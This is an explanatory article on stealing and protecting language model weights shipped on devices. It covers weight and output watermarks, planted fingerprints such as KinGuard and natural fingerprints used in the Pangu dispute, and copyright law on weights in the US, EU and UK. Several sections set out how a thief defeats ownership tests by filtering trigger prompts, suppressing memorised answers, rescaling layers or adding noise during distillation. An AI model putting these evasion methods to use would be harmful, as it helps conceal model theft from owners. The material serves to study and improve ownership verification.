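A business that fine-tunes an open model such as Gemma or Qwen and ships it to customers is therefore in the position these attacks assume. Wang and colleagues consider this the normal case, because training a model from scratch costs too much for most companies. It's harder to say how vulnerable Gemini Nano 4 would be if Google used such a scheme, because that depends on how much additional training separates it from Gemma 4. The private models in these experiments had only a few rounds of fine-tuning, and much longer training might change the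 directions of the weight vectors more.

Apple trains its own base models and could keep them secret, leaving a thief no public reference. Wang and colleagues accept that ArrowCloak, and perhaps the simpler schemes too, may still work in that case. The protection would last only until a readable copy of the base model leaked, because a thief could then use that copy as the reference for every later model the company fine-tuned from it.

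Some schemes may not protect even a model with no public relative. Collapse uses the checkpoint only in its third step, after removing the low-rank masks by comparing copies. LoRO only adds a low-rank mask to the weights, so if it keeps changing that mask, the comparison alone might expose the model. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this case.

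## Can an owner prove that a copied model is theirs?

An owner can often identify a copied model if the thief has done little to disguise it, but a thief who expects to be tested is much harder to catch. In 2025, researchers mostly evaded ten published methods that try to identify copies by querying a suspect model through its API. Examining the model's weights gives the owner more information, but the owner must first obtain them.

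A fingerprint is any property, natural or planted, that identifies a model and its descendants, whereas a watermark is something the owner adds on purpose. Researchers use the two words loosely. In their survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) use "fingerprinting" for every method of identifying a model, including watermarks in the weights.

| Evidence | What the owner needs | What a thief with the weights can try |
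|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | The suspect's weights | Fine-tune, prune (delete weights), quantize or reorder them |
| Watermark in the outputs | A lot of the suspect's text | Switch the watermark off, rephrase the text |
| Planted trigger and response | Permission to send prompts | Block odd prompts, suppress the answers, fine-tune, merge with another model |
| Natural fingerprint | The weights, or answers to prompts | Rescale the weights, block prompts, train much further |

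A thief can also distil the stolen model into a new one, which leaves no trace in the weights but may carry over some of the behaviour.

The owner's access to the copy depends on what the thief does with it. If the copy is in a phone app, the owner can try to extract it with the same tools thieves use. If it runs behind a website, the owner can only send it prompts, and the thief controls both the weights and the software that produces the answers. *iSeal* (2025), a proposal for a more secure fingerprint, argues that this control defeats most existing tests.

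Simple evidence can be enough to prove crude copying. In 2024, Llama3-V's developers withdrew the model after public scrutiny showed that they had built it from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without credit.

### A hidden message in the weights

To hide a message in the weights, the owner picks some of them, w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub>, and makes a secret table X of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. Bit j is then

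b<sub>j</sub> = 1 if Σ<sub>i</sub> X<sub>ji</sub>w<sub>i</sub> > 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the weights are 4, −2, 1 and 3, and the secret rows are (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1). The three sums are −2, 4 and −2, so the weights decode to 010. If the owner wants the message 110, they can change the weights to 5, −1, 1 and 2. The sums become 1, 5 and −3, which decode to 110.

These changes are large because there are only four weights. In a table of 16.8 million weights, shifting each one by about 1/4,000 of its typical size is enough to flip a typical bit, because the millions of tiny shifts add up. The owner makes the shifts during training or shortly afterwards, while checking that the model still works.

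An unrelated model should match each bit half the time, so it would match a 64-bit message by luck about once in 18 quintillion tries. But this calculation assumes that the owner chose the key before seeing the suspect model. Anyone who has a model's weights can invent a key that decodes them to any message they like. The owner can rule this out by publishing a hash of the key and the message before releasing the model.

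Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization all disturb the sums, so the owner has to make them large enough to survive. A thief can also reorder the weights without changing the model's answers, and the owner's key will then point to the wrong weights. The owner has a good chance of undoing this because they still have the original weights, and the ArrowMatch attack showed how well someone with a closely related model can put shuffled columns back in order.

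### A device that refuses unmarked models

A device can check for a watermark while a model runs, without waiting for a dispute. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for companies that sell phones and other devices with a language model installed. It is meant to guard against resellers who replace that model with an unauthorised one.

AttestLLM reads its message from what a layer does, not directly from the weights. The device stores a secret input for each layer and a secret key table. It feeds the input into the layer, multiplies the output by the key and compares the result with the expected bits. The procedure runs as follows:

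1. After every 100 tokens, a protected virtual machine picks a few layers at random.
2. The device copies those layers into the protected memory.
3. The virtual machine decodes their bits, an average of 20 per layer.
4. If any bit is wrong, the device stops the model and resets.

In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, every marked model passed and every unmarked one failed. The checks made each token take 8% to 9% longer on average. Someone who alters only a few layers may escape one check, but is unlikely to escape many. If t of a model's L layers are altered and the device checks k of them in each of r rounds, the chance of escaping is

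P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]<sup>r</sup>

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 4 of 36 layers altered and 4 checked each time, the chance is 61% for one round and about 0.7% for ten, which takes 1,000 tokens.

An owner also shouldn't assume that an unmarked model has only a 50% chance of matching each bit. Unmarked models in these tests matched between 55% and 81% of the bits. The designers adjust the key and the model together, so the key probably fits the original model fairly well even before they mark it. If the bits were independent, a layer would match all 20 about once in a million times at 50% per bit, but about once in 87 times at 80%.

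AttestLLM protects the device maker's hardware more than its model. A thief can copy the marked model to an ordinary computer, where nothing checks it. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the operating system can be trusted, which is reasonable for a phone in a warehouse but not for one whose owner has replaced the system.

### Secret prompts, and how many have to work

A planted fingerprint lets the owner test a suspected copy without seeing its weights. The owner trains the model to give an unlikely answer to each of a set of rare, secret questions. If a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, it probably contains the owner's model.

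An innocent model might produce some of the expected answers by chance. If it does so with probability p for each of n triggers, and the triggers are independent, the probability of at least k matches is

P = Σ<sub>i=k</sub><sup>n</sup> C(n, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup>

This table gives the chance of falsely accusing one innocent model with a set of 16 triggers:

| Matches required | If p is 1% | If p is 5% |
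|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 7 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 or more | 1 in 91 | 1 in 5 |
| 4 or more | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 143 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 2.9 million |

A single match is therefore weak evidence. The result also depends heavily on p, which the owner must measure by testing the triggers on many unrelated models. An owner who tests many models for copying needs a stricter threshold. If they test 10,000 unrelated models and require four matches, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 15% even when p is 1%.

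The calculation is too optimistic if the triggers resemble one another, because a model that happens to give one expected answer may then give several. It can also mislead an owner who started from a public checkpoint, because other companies may have legitimately built models from the same one. The owner should include such models when measuring p.

### A thief who expects the test

Designers of planted fingerprints have usually checked that they survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten fingerprinting methods against a thief who wants to remove the evidence. The thief has the weights, runs a public API and knows how the owner's method works, but doesn't know the secret triggers. The paper assumes the thief has no other equally good model, since a thief who had one could use it to rewrite every answer,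 or use it instead of stealing.

Most of the attacks work without finding the triggers. A model assigns an unusually high probability to an answer it has memorised, so the thief's software looks for tokens with a suspiciously high probability near the start of an answer and picks different ones. If the planted answer were "Paris", the software would also block variants such as "paris". A more elaborate version generates several continuations, finds a word that appears in all of them and makes that word less likely.

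The owner can't easily avoid this by training the model less heavily on the answers, because fine-tuning is more likely to erase answers to which the model assigns lower probability.

Other fingerprints use strings of apparent gibberish that a computer search has found to produce a particular answer. These are easy to block because ordinary users wouldn't type them. A thief can run each prompt through a small language model and measure its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. Prompts from the RoFL method scored so much higher than real users' messages that a filter could remove almost all of them without affecting the service.

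The attacks completely defeated eight of the ten methods and hid 94% and 65% of the triggers in the other two. Some of these figures depend on how strictly the owner compares answers. When the owner accepted the secret word anywhere in the reply, the attacks hid 95% of the triggers for Chain&Hash and about 90% for FPEdit, where the model also lost up to a tenth of its benchmark performance.

The number of triggers matters when an attack only partly succeeds. In one test, 12.5% of the triggers still worked, which would be two out of 16. At a p of 1%, an innocent model would match at least that many once in 91 tests. With 128 triggers, the same rate would give 16 matches, and an innocent model would have about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of matching at least that many. Adding triggers doesn't help if the thief blocks all of them.

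Nasery and colleagues recommend triggers that look like normal questions, answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, and tests that don't require an exact match. They tested chat models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of models that run on phones.

### KinGuard: planting knowledge instead of a password

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) follow much of that advice in *KinGuard*. They invented two families with six members in total, wrote more than 300 short texts about the members' jobs, habits and relationships, and trained the model on these texts. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of a text and measures how many words and phrases its continuation shares with the real second half. The owner does the same with ordinary texts for comparison.

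The prompts read naturally, with a perplexity of about 15, compared with 1,048 for an older planted fingerprint and more than 11,000 for one based on gibberish. A known method for extracting planted answers from models found none.

KinGuard's score is the probability that a randomly chosen family text gets a better continuation than a randomly chosen ordinary text. A model that has never seen the families should score about 50%, and the unmarked model in the test scored 55%. Marked models scored 100% at first. The researchers then fine-tuned them on three public data sets:

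| Model | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 69% | 98% | 62% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 81% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 98% | 92% |

The fingerprint remained clear in Qwen, but LLaMA2's 62% is not far above an unmarked model's score, so it would be weak evidence of theft.

Xu and colleagues say that KinGuard consistently beat the earlier methods. The comparison isn't fair, because they scored those methods by the share of triggers that worked. A score of 50% would be worthless as evidence of ownership for KinGuard but very strong evidence for a method that uses a set of secret passwords. Even by the paper's own figures, the older method ProFLingo did better on LLaMA2 after two of the three rounds of fine-tuning. KinGuard's advantage over other planted fingerprints is more convincing. Fine-tuning completely erased those fingerprints from both LLaMA models. Merging LLaMA2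 with a model trained for mathematics also removed them quickly, while KinGuard's score stayed near 100%.

It is less certain that the model has learned facts about the families rather than memorised the texts, because training went through the collection 300 times and the test measures overlap in wording. If the model has memorised the texts, a thief might be able to detect its unusual confidence, as with other planted answers. The researchers didn't try the attacks that Nasery's team used.

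Testing a suspect model also exposes the secret triggers to a thief, who can log the prompts and train the model to answer them differently. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested this by leaking half the triggers to an attacker, whose fine-tuning eventually stopped the leaked triggers from working. Fingerprints split into several parts resisted this attack better, and eight parts worked better than four, because the attacker saw only some of the parts. An owner should therefore use a few triggers at a time and keep the rest for a later test.

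### Marking a model that is already in an app

All these methods require the owner to mark the model before shipping it. Many app developers don't know how, and the files in their finished apps are read-only. Huang and colleagues built THEMIS so that an app store could add the mark for them.

The tool extracts the model from the app and rebuilds it as a file that software can edit. It then changes the final layer so that pictures with a small secret pattern get a particular wrong label. If T is a table of the values entering that layer for the marked pictures, W is the layer's weights and b is a fixed adjustment, the layer normally produces TW + b. THEMIS swaps the scores of the right and wrong labels in this result to get the output it wants, Z, and calculates new weights directly:

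W′ = T<sup>+</sup>(Z − b)

Here T<sup>+</sup> is the pseudo-inverse of T, which gives the closest solution when no exact one exists. This needs no training. Finally, the tool puts the edited model back into the app.

The tool succeeded with 327 of 403 real Android apps (81%). Most failures came from apps that resist repackaging or from encrypted models that the tool couldn't extract. The mark can make the model less accurate if the app store has no suitable pictures. In the worst such case, a model's accuracy at recognising traffic signs fell from 88% to 75%. With plenty of data, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every test.

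The researchers compared 100 marked models with 100 clean ones and set the threshold for calling a suspect a copy at 40% of the marked pictures. All the clean models stayed well below it. But with only 100 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is high for a store that scans many thousands of apps.

Huang and colleagues report that the mark also survived three attacks that train a new model on the marked model's answers. They didn't test fine-tuning or pruning because the models in apps are read-only. That reason is weak, since THEMIS shows how to make them editable, and a thief who did the same could retrain or replace the final layer. The experiments also covered only models that classify images, and a store can't add a mark to copies that people have already taken.

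An owner can sometimes create a test after release without changing the model. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echoes of Ownership* for models that accept both pictures and text. They made tiny changes to an image until the model answered a set question with a set phrase. At the same time, they trained a second copy of the model to resist, so that the images would still work on fine-tuned versions. On ten fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, the images worked between 33% and 81% of the time. One of the trigger questions was "Detecting copyright", which a thief could block without any special software.

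### Watermarks in the text

One common way to watermark text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the division changes with the preceding token. The software slightly raises the scores of green tokens, and the owner later counts how many appear in a text. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. About one in 70,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance.

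A thief who has the weights can skip the watermarking step. The watermark is more useful against someone who distils a model through its API, because the student model may also learn to prefer the green tokens.

The attack *δ-STEAL* makes a student model less likely to pick up its teacher's watermark. The thief collects the teacher's answers, then adds random noise to the numbers that represent each token before training the student on them. The words stay the same, but the watermark's small preference for green tokens becomes harder to learn. In the experiments, the students were LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, trained on 10,000 examples of watermarked text. With the green-token watermark and the most noise, the detector missed 96.95% of the Mistral student's texts and 83.14% of the LLaMA-2 student's.

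Noise can also damage the student. On the MMLU knowledge test, Mistral's score fell from 58.6% to 42.3% with the smallest amount of noise in the main tests, and to 39.3% with ten times as much. LLaMA-2 lost at most 1.5 percentage points with the same watermark and 2.6 with another.

The attack became less effective as the thief used more stolen examples. With 100 examples, the detector missed 97.95% of the LLaMA-2 student's texts, but with 100,000 it missed only 45.3%. The noise probably explains little of the first figure, because a student trained on 100 examples has hardly begun to copy its teacher. Distillation on the scale of the 2026 campaigns against Claude would use far more than 100,000 examples.

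These percentages also describe single texts, whereas an owner can collect thousands. If the detector misses 96.95% of the copied model's texts, it still flags about 61 in a sample of 2,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts, it would flag about 20 of 2,000 texts from an unrelated model, and almost never as many as 61. The owner could therefore still have a strong case after the attack's best result, as long as they know how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary texts.

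The same reasoning applies to one of the ten methods that Nasery's team attacked. Its designers train the model to prefer green tokens when it answers questions on one subject, such as health. Because the preference is in the weights, changing the software doesn't remove it. The attack hid the watermark in 65% of answers. In the other 35%, the owner's test gave a result that a model that wasn't copied should produce less than 1% of the time. Thirty-five such results in 100 answers would be overwhelming evidence if the answers were independent. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries would help the owner, and consider this approach more secure than memorised answers. They warn that a thief who worked out the subject could make the model refuse questions about it.

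### Natural fingerprints and the Pangu dispute

An owner who planted no identifying mark in a model may still be able to identify a copy, because training leaves patterns in the weights that further training doesn't fully erase. In July 2025, a paper used such a pattern to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked at the four main weight tables in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. These tables are usually called Q, K, V and O. For each table they did the following:

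1. Calculate the standard deviation of its weights, σ<sub>l</sub>, in every layer l. This measures how widely the weights are spread.
2. Subtract the average of these values over all layers and divide by their own standard deviation. The result is a curve that shows which layers have unusually large or small spreads.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. A value of 1 means that they have the same shape, and 0 means no linear relation.

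Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave closely matching curves for models known to share an origin, including one that Alibaba had made by "upcycling", or turning an ordinary model into one with many experts. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had probably made Pangu by upcycling Qwen, and accused the company of misreporting how it trained the model.

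Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied this the same month. It said it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Alibaba released Qwen-2.5 14B under an Apache licence, which lets others build on it, so the dispute was largely about whether Huawei had been honest about Pangu's origin.

The similarity is striking, but the paper doesn't show how often unrelated models would look this similar. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, not far below the result for Pangu. Teams that use similar designs and training methods might get similar curves without sharing any weights. The curves also tend to change gradually from layer to layer, so their few dozen points are not independent, and two curves can have a high correlation by coincidence. There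 is no equivalent here of the binomial calculation for secret triggers, because nobody chose the pattern at random.

The paper also contains careless mistakes. It gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and its reference list credits ProFLingo to the wrong people. These mistakes don't affect the correlations, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements.

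A deliberate thief could probably defeat this test without any training. A transformer multiplies the results of Q and K, so doubling one table and halving the other leaves the model's answers unchanged. By choosing a different factor for each layer, a thief could give the curves almost any shape. The owner could respond by comparing the product of the two spreads, which stays the same, but the thief might then find another way to hide the copying.

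Comparing the weights more directly would give stronger evidence. ArrowMatch showed that fine-tuned weight columns keep almost the same directions as the public columns they came from. Independently trained models are very unlikely to match that closely across thousands of columns. Trillions of tokens of further training might still weaken the match.

Natural fingerprints are also less useful to companies that start from a public checkpoint. If two companies both fine-tune Gemma, their weights will be very similar even though neither copied the other. The owner has to show that the suspect model contains the changes from the owner's training, which are much smaller than the weights both models inherited from Gemma. A planted mark avoids this problem because it isn't in the public model.

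Fingerprints based on natural behaviour are easier to collect but also easier to misuse. *iSeal* points out that anyone who can query a model can extract the same features and falsely claim to own it. According to Nasery and colleagues, some methods also choose from a fixed list of known models, so they can't recognise a model that isn't on the list. Yoon and colleagues warn that their method may not work on models with fewer than a billion parameters, including many of the models on phones.

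### Copies that nobody sees

All this evidence requires the owner to find a suspect first. Li and colleagues, who designed TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard, objected to watermarks for this reason. If a company runs a stolen model only on its own computers, a better watermark would not help, because the owner has no API to query or file to examine and may never learn that the copy exists.

Hidden use sometimes becomes visible. An employee may report it, the company may start selling a product based on the model, or someone may post the file online, as happened with Miqu. If the owner has other grounds for a lawsuit, a court might order the company to hand over its weights. A mark in the weights would then be more useful than secret prompts, because the company could not hide the mark with filters.

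The risk of such a discovery may discourage a business with a reputation to lose. The owner can prepare for one at little cost by marking each customer's copy differently, which could also show who leaked the file. But two dishonest customers could find where the marks differ by comparing their copies, and identifying the leaker doesn't undo the leak.

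## Does copyright cover model weights?

In the United States, copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the question is open. No court anywhere seems to have decided it, though courts have ruled on whether weights can contain illegal copies of other people's work. Those cases matter more to a company that ships its model to users than to one that keeps the model on a server.

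### The code and the numbers

An app with a language model contains both code and weights, and copyright law treats the two differently. In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) explain that the software that trains and runs a model can be copyrighted as a computer program, but the mathematical method behind it can't. They call the status of the weights an open question.

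A thief's legal position may therefore depend on how they steal the model. The DEMISTIFY tool takes an app's code along with its model, so anyone who uses it copies software that copyright almost certainly protects. Someone who takes "weights.bin" from Chrome's folder and runs it with LiteRT-LM, which Google has open-sourced, may not need any of Google's private code. Model files can also include a description of the network's structure. Engineers designed that structure, so the description arguably has a better claim to protection than the weights, but protecting it would help little if the architecture is already public.

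### The argument against protection in the United States

US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule by trying to register a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a federal judge and then an appeals court upheld the refusal. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The denial leaves the appeals court's decision in place but is not a ruling on the question.

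Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply the same rule to weights. The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a customer who instructs an artist. The customer chooses the subject, but the artist makes the picture. Henderson and Lemley think a company that trains a model is in a similar position. It chooses the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the billions of weights.

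*Thaler* doesn't settle whether copyright covers model weights, because Thaler named the machine as the only author. A company that sued over stolen weights would name its engineers as authors and describe their work.

US law also denies copyright to any procedure, process, system or method of operation. Henderson and Lemley consider weights functional because they determine how a computer turns an input into an output. But object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs, is functional too, and Apple established in a 1983 appeal against Franklin, a rival computer maker, that copying it can infringe copyright even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of a program that somebody wrote, while weights aren't translated from anything a person wrote.

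That answer again depends on the authorship argument. If a court decided that engineers authored a model's weights, the weights' usefulness might not defeat their copyright claim, since copyright protects useful programs.

US copyright doesn't protect facts, however much it costs to collect them. In *Feist*, a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court held that an alphabetical list of names and numbers wasn't original enough for copyright. A company therefore can't get copyright in its weights just by showing that training cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

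### The case for protection

A company's best argument for copyright in its weights is probably that its engineers made creative choices. They select and clean the data, design the network, choose the training settings, compare the results and decide when to stop. They can also steer the model's behavior. Henderson and Lemley mention, for example, researchers who trained models to express particular political viewpoints. Franceschelli and colleagues leave open whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings is enough to make someone the author of the weights.

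A camera records the image automatically, but the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer could be an author because of choices such as pose and lighting. A lawyer could make a similar argument for the engineers who train a model. The argument is weaker for engineers because a photographer has a fair idea of what the picture will look like, whereas an engineer can predict some of a model's behaviour but hardly any of its individual weights.

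A company might instead claim copyright in a compilation. US law protects a creative selection or arrangement of material, even when whoever made it doesn't own the items in it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps most model makers, because collecting whatever is available on the internet isn't a creative selection. Franceschelli and colleagues think that data sets for fine-tuning a model on a specific subject are more likely to qualify. A firm whose doctors chose every example for a medical model would have a better claim than a company that filtered a copy of the web.

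But the firm's claim would be to the data set, not to the weights that the thief took. The model would count as a derivative work only if it were "substantially similar" to something in the data. Henderson and Lemley expect this to be rare, and the weights are numbers that bear little resemblance to medical notes.

The argument is stronger if the model has memorised some of its training text. A company could train a model to memorise text it owns, then argue that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. Henderson and Lemley find this technically dubious. They also doubt that AI companies would try it, because writers and publishers use the same argument against them.

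The KinGuard fingerprint, which trains a model on short texts about two invented families, already comes close to this. If a person wrote such texts, the owner might have copyright in them and could claim that a stolen model contains copies. Even if a court agreed, the owner would have rights only in the texts, so a thief who trained the model to forget them could keep the rest of it.

US copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added, so a company that fine-tuned a public checkpoint such as Qwen could at most claim copyright in its own changes.

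Henderson and Lemley also want legislation, rather than companies' private terms, to decide which uses of AI are acceptable. Their argument against copyright in weights doesn't depend on that preference, but a court might give more credit to engineers' choices than they do. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, calls it an open question whether copyright covers weights.

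### Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA

Meta came close to testing whether copyright covers model weights in 2023. It had offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone leaked them. In March, Meta began sending takedown notices against unofficial copies under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). One went to GitHub, a code-sharing website. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up, as the model spread and people contested the notices.

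A takedown notice is only a claim of copyright. A website that acts on it promptly can avoid liability for what its user posted, so it has good reason to remove the file without checking whether copyright covers weights. If the user formally objects, the site can restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender goes to court. No court ruled on Meta's claim to the LLaMA weights.

### The European Union

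EU law protects a computer program if it is its author's own intellectual creation. A company could argue that the weights are part of the program, because the software can't answer a question without them. An opponent could respond that the weights are data the software uses. LiteRT-LM, for example, can run either Gemini Nano or Gemma, just as a music player can play different songs. Even if weights count as part of a program, the company still has to show that a person's creative choices shaped them.

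The EU's database right avoids the authorship problem because it protects investment and doesn't require creativity. It lasts 15 years and lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, which would fit the theft of a weights file very well. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Sousa e Silva, 2024) examines whether the right covers weights. Franceschelli and colleagues cite it in suggesting that owners could protect weights as collections of separately retrievable numbers.

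One serious difficulty with treating model weights as a database is that EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean items that keep their value when separated, such as the phone numbers in a directory. A single weight means nothing without the rest of the network.

The right also protects investment in obtaining, checking or presenting existing data. In a 2004 case about lists of horse races, the Court of Justice held that the cost of creating data doesn't count. Training creates the weights, so most of the money a company spends on it may not count either. The company could reply that training extracts information that was already in the text, but it would have to persuade a court that the weights are that information.

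The right is also limited to makers based in the EU. Mistral could claim it, but Apple and Google would probably have to show that a European subsidiary made the investment.

### The United Kingdom

A UK rule seems to suit weights better than anything in US or EU law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating the work as its author, and protection lasts 50 years. A company that gathered the data, rented the chips and ran the training would be a natural candidate for author of the weights.

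The weights would still have to be a type of work that the rule covers, most likely a literary work. The Act counts tables, compilations and computer programs as literary works, so weights could plausibly count too. However, The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights*, an Indian commentary that also discusses UK law, describes weights as hard to fit into the category.

Originality is a bigger obstacle. British courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it's hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test. If the company relies on its engineers' choices to meet it, it is making the same argument it would make in the US.

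The rule may not last either. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on removing it, among other changes, though Parliament doesn't appear to have done so yet. The UK also kept its own version of the database right after leaving the EU, and the same doubts apply to it.

### Can weights contain copies of other people's work?

Copyright can also be a problem for the company that trained the model. If its weights contain copies of songs, books or photographs, the company may be distributing those copies every time it ships the model.

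Franceschelli and colleagues argue that training is a form of compression. They tested Llama 3 70B on a famous nonsense sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After the first word, the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each of the remaining words a probability above 0.9. A model that had learned only what English sentences usually mean would not give those words such high probabilities, so it must have memorised the phrase. Chomsky's sentence appears in a great many texts, though, so the result is only weak evidence about text that appears once in a model's training data.

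A model is too small to memorise all of its training text. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which need about 17 bits each, while its 70 billion weights have 16 bits each. The training text is therefore about 230 times larger than the model. (The paper prints both sizes a million times too large, but the ratio is right.) For Apple's 3-billion-parameter model, with 14 trillion training tokens and two bits per weight, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 40,000.

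This suggests that a small, compressed model on a phone contains much less of its training data than a large cloud model, but it could still contain some. The lyrics of a 400-token song take up less than one kilobyte even without compression, and Apple's model has about 750,000 kilobytes of weights.

### Munich and London

Two courts ruled within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

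| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain copies? | The court found that it did | Getty accepted that it didn't |
| Legal question about the model | Is memorising a work the same as reproducing it? | Can a model be an "infringing copy" if it contains no copy? |
| Answer | Yes | No |
| Who appealed | OpenAI | Getty |

#### Memorised songs

German law allows people to copy works to analyse them for patterns, which is called text and data mining. According to *GEMA v Suno*, the law firm Bristows' account of a later case, the Munich court held that this exception covers the copies needed for the analysis, but not keeping whole works in a model's weights.

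The same court gave more detailed reasoning on July 31, 2026, when it ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. GEMA had given Suno's model the lyrics, title and style of well-known songs, without describing the melody, and some of the results were recognisably the original tunes. The court concluded that the model had memorised them. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which also store a work as numbers and discard some of the detail.

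GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times to get its example of one song, but only four times for another. A tune that appears once in 176 attempts is weaker evidence of a stored copy, though a model that picks its output partly at random could memorise a tune and still rarely produce it. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), the court rejected a claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who might need 176 attempts can't get a song whenever they choose.

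Some copyright experts reject the idea of memorisation. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they argue that a model stores information in scattered fragments and puts a work together only when someone prompts it. But a ZIP file also contains no readable page until software reconstructs it, so scattered storage alone doesn't rule out memorisation. The share of the work that comes from the weights rather than the prompt matters more.

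#### An infringing copy that isn't a copy

Getty had dropped its claim about training, so the London court didn't decide whether training on Getty's photographs was legal. Getty still claimed secondary infringement, which covers businesses that import or distribute infringing copies made by someone else. Under UK law, an imported "article" counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

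Getty argued that Stability AI could not have made the model without copying its photographs, so the model was an infringing copy even though it contained none of them. The judge agreed that an "article" could be intangible, as a model is. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the weights had never stored one. Training had changed the weights, but they held only learned patterns and features, according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025).

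Popple and Acton (2026), lawyers at Taylor Wessing, point out that Getty never alleged in the London case that Stable Diffusion stores copies. Another claimant could bring evidence of memorisation to an English court and get a different result. News reports nonetheless often treat the two courts as disagreeing about how models work. PPC Land, for instance, describes the London ruling as a finding that Stable Diffusion doesn't store copies.

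#### The appeals

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case was still before Munich's higher court when Bristows wrote about it in summer 2026. The Suno judgment can also be appealed.

The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point was new and could affect software in general. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Neither country seems to have an appeal judgment yet.

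The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the German question in a case that a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, brought against Google. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the judges, and even if Google were liable for Gemini's answers, the model's weights wouldn't necessarily count as a copy.

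### What changes when the provider ships the model

The location of the weights matters in both countries. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a download and as an online service. Popple and Acton note that only the download brings weights into the UK, because the online service runs on servers elsewhere. If Getty wins its appeal, Stability AI could probably avoid liability for importing the model by offering only the online service, but a company that sells phones with a model inside doesn't have that option.

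In the Suno case, the Munich court found a reproduction in Germany because Suno kept its model on servers there to serve German users. By the same reasoning, every phone in Germany with a model that has memorised a protected song would hold another copy. The court also banned Suno from offering the model in Germany, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. A cloud provider can obey such an order by blocking German users, but an on-device provider has already put the model on its customers' phones.

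Popple and Acton warn that a win for Getty might also affect third parties, such as customers and partners. The UK's import rule exempts private and domestic use, so an ordinary phone owner faces little risk from it. But a business that imports or distributes a model could be liable if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy. That might include an app developer who builds on someone else's public checkpoint.

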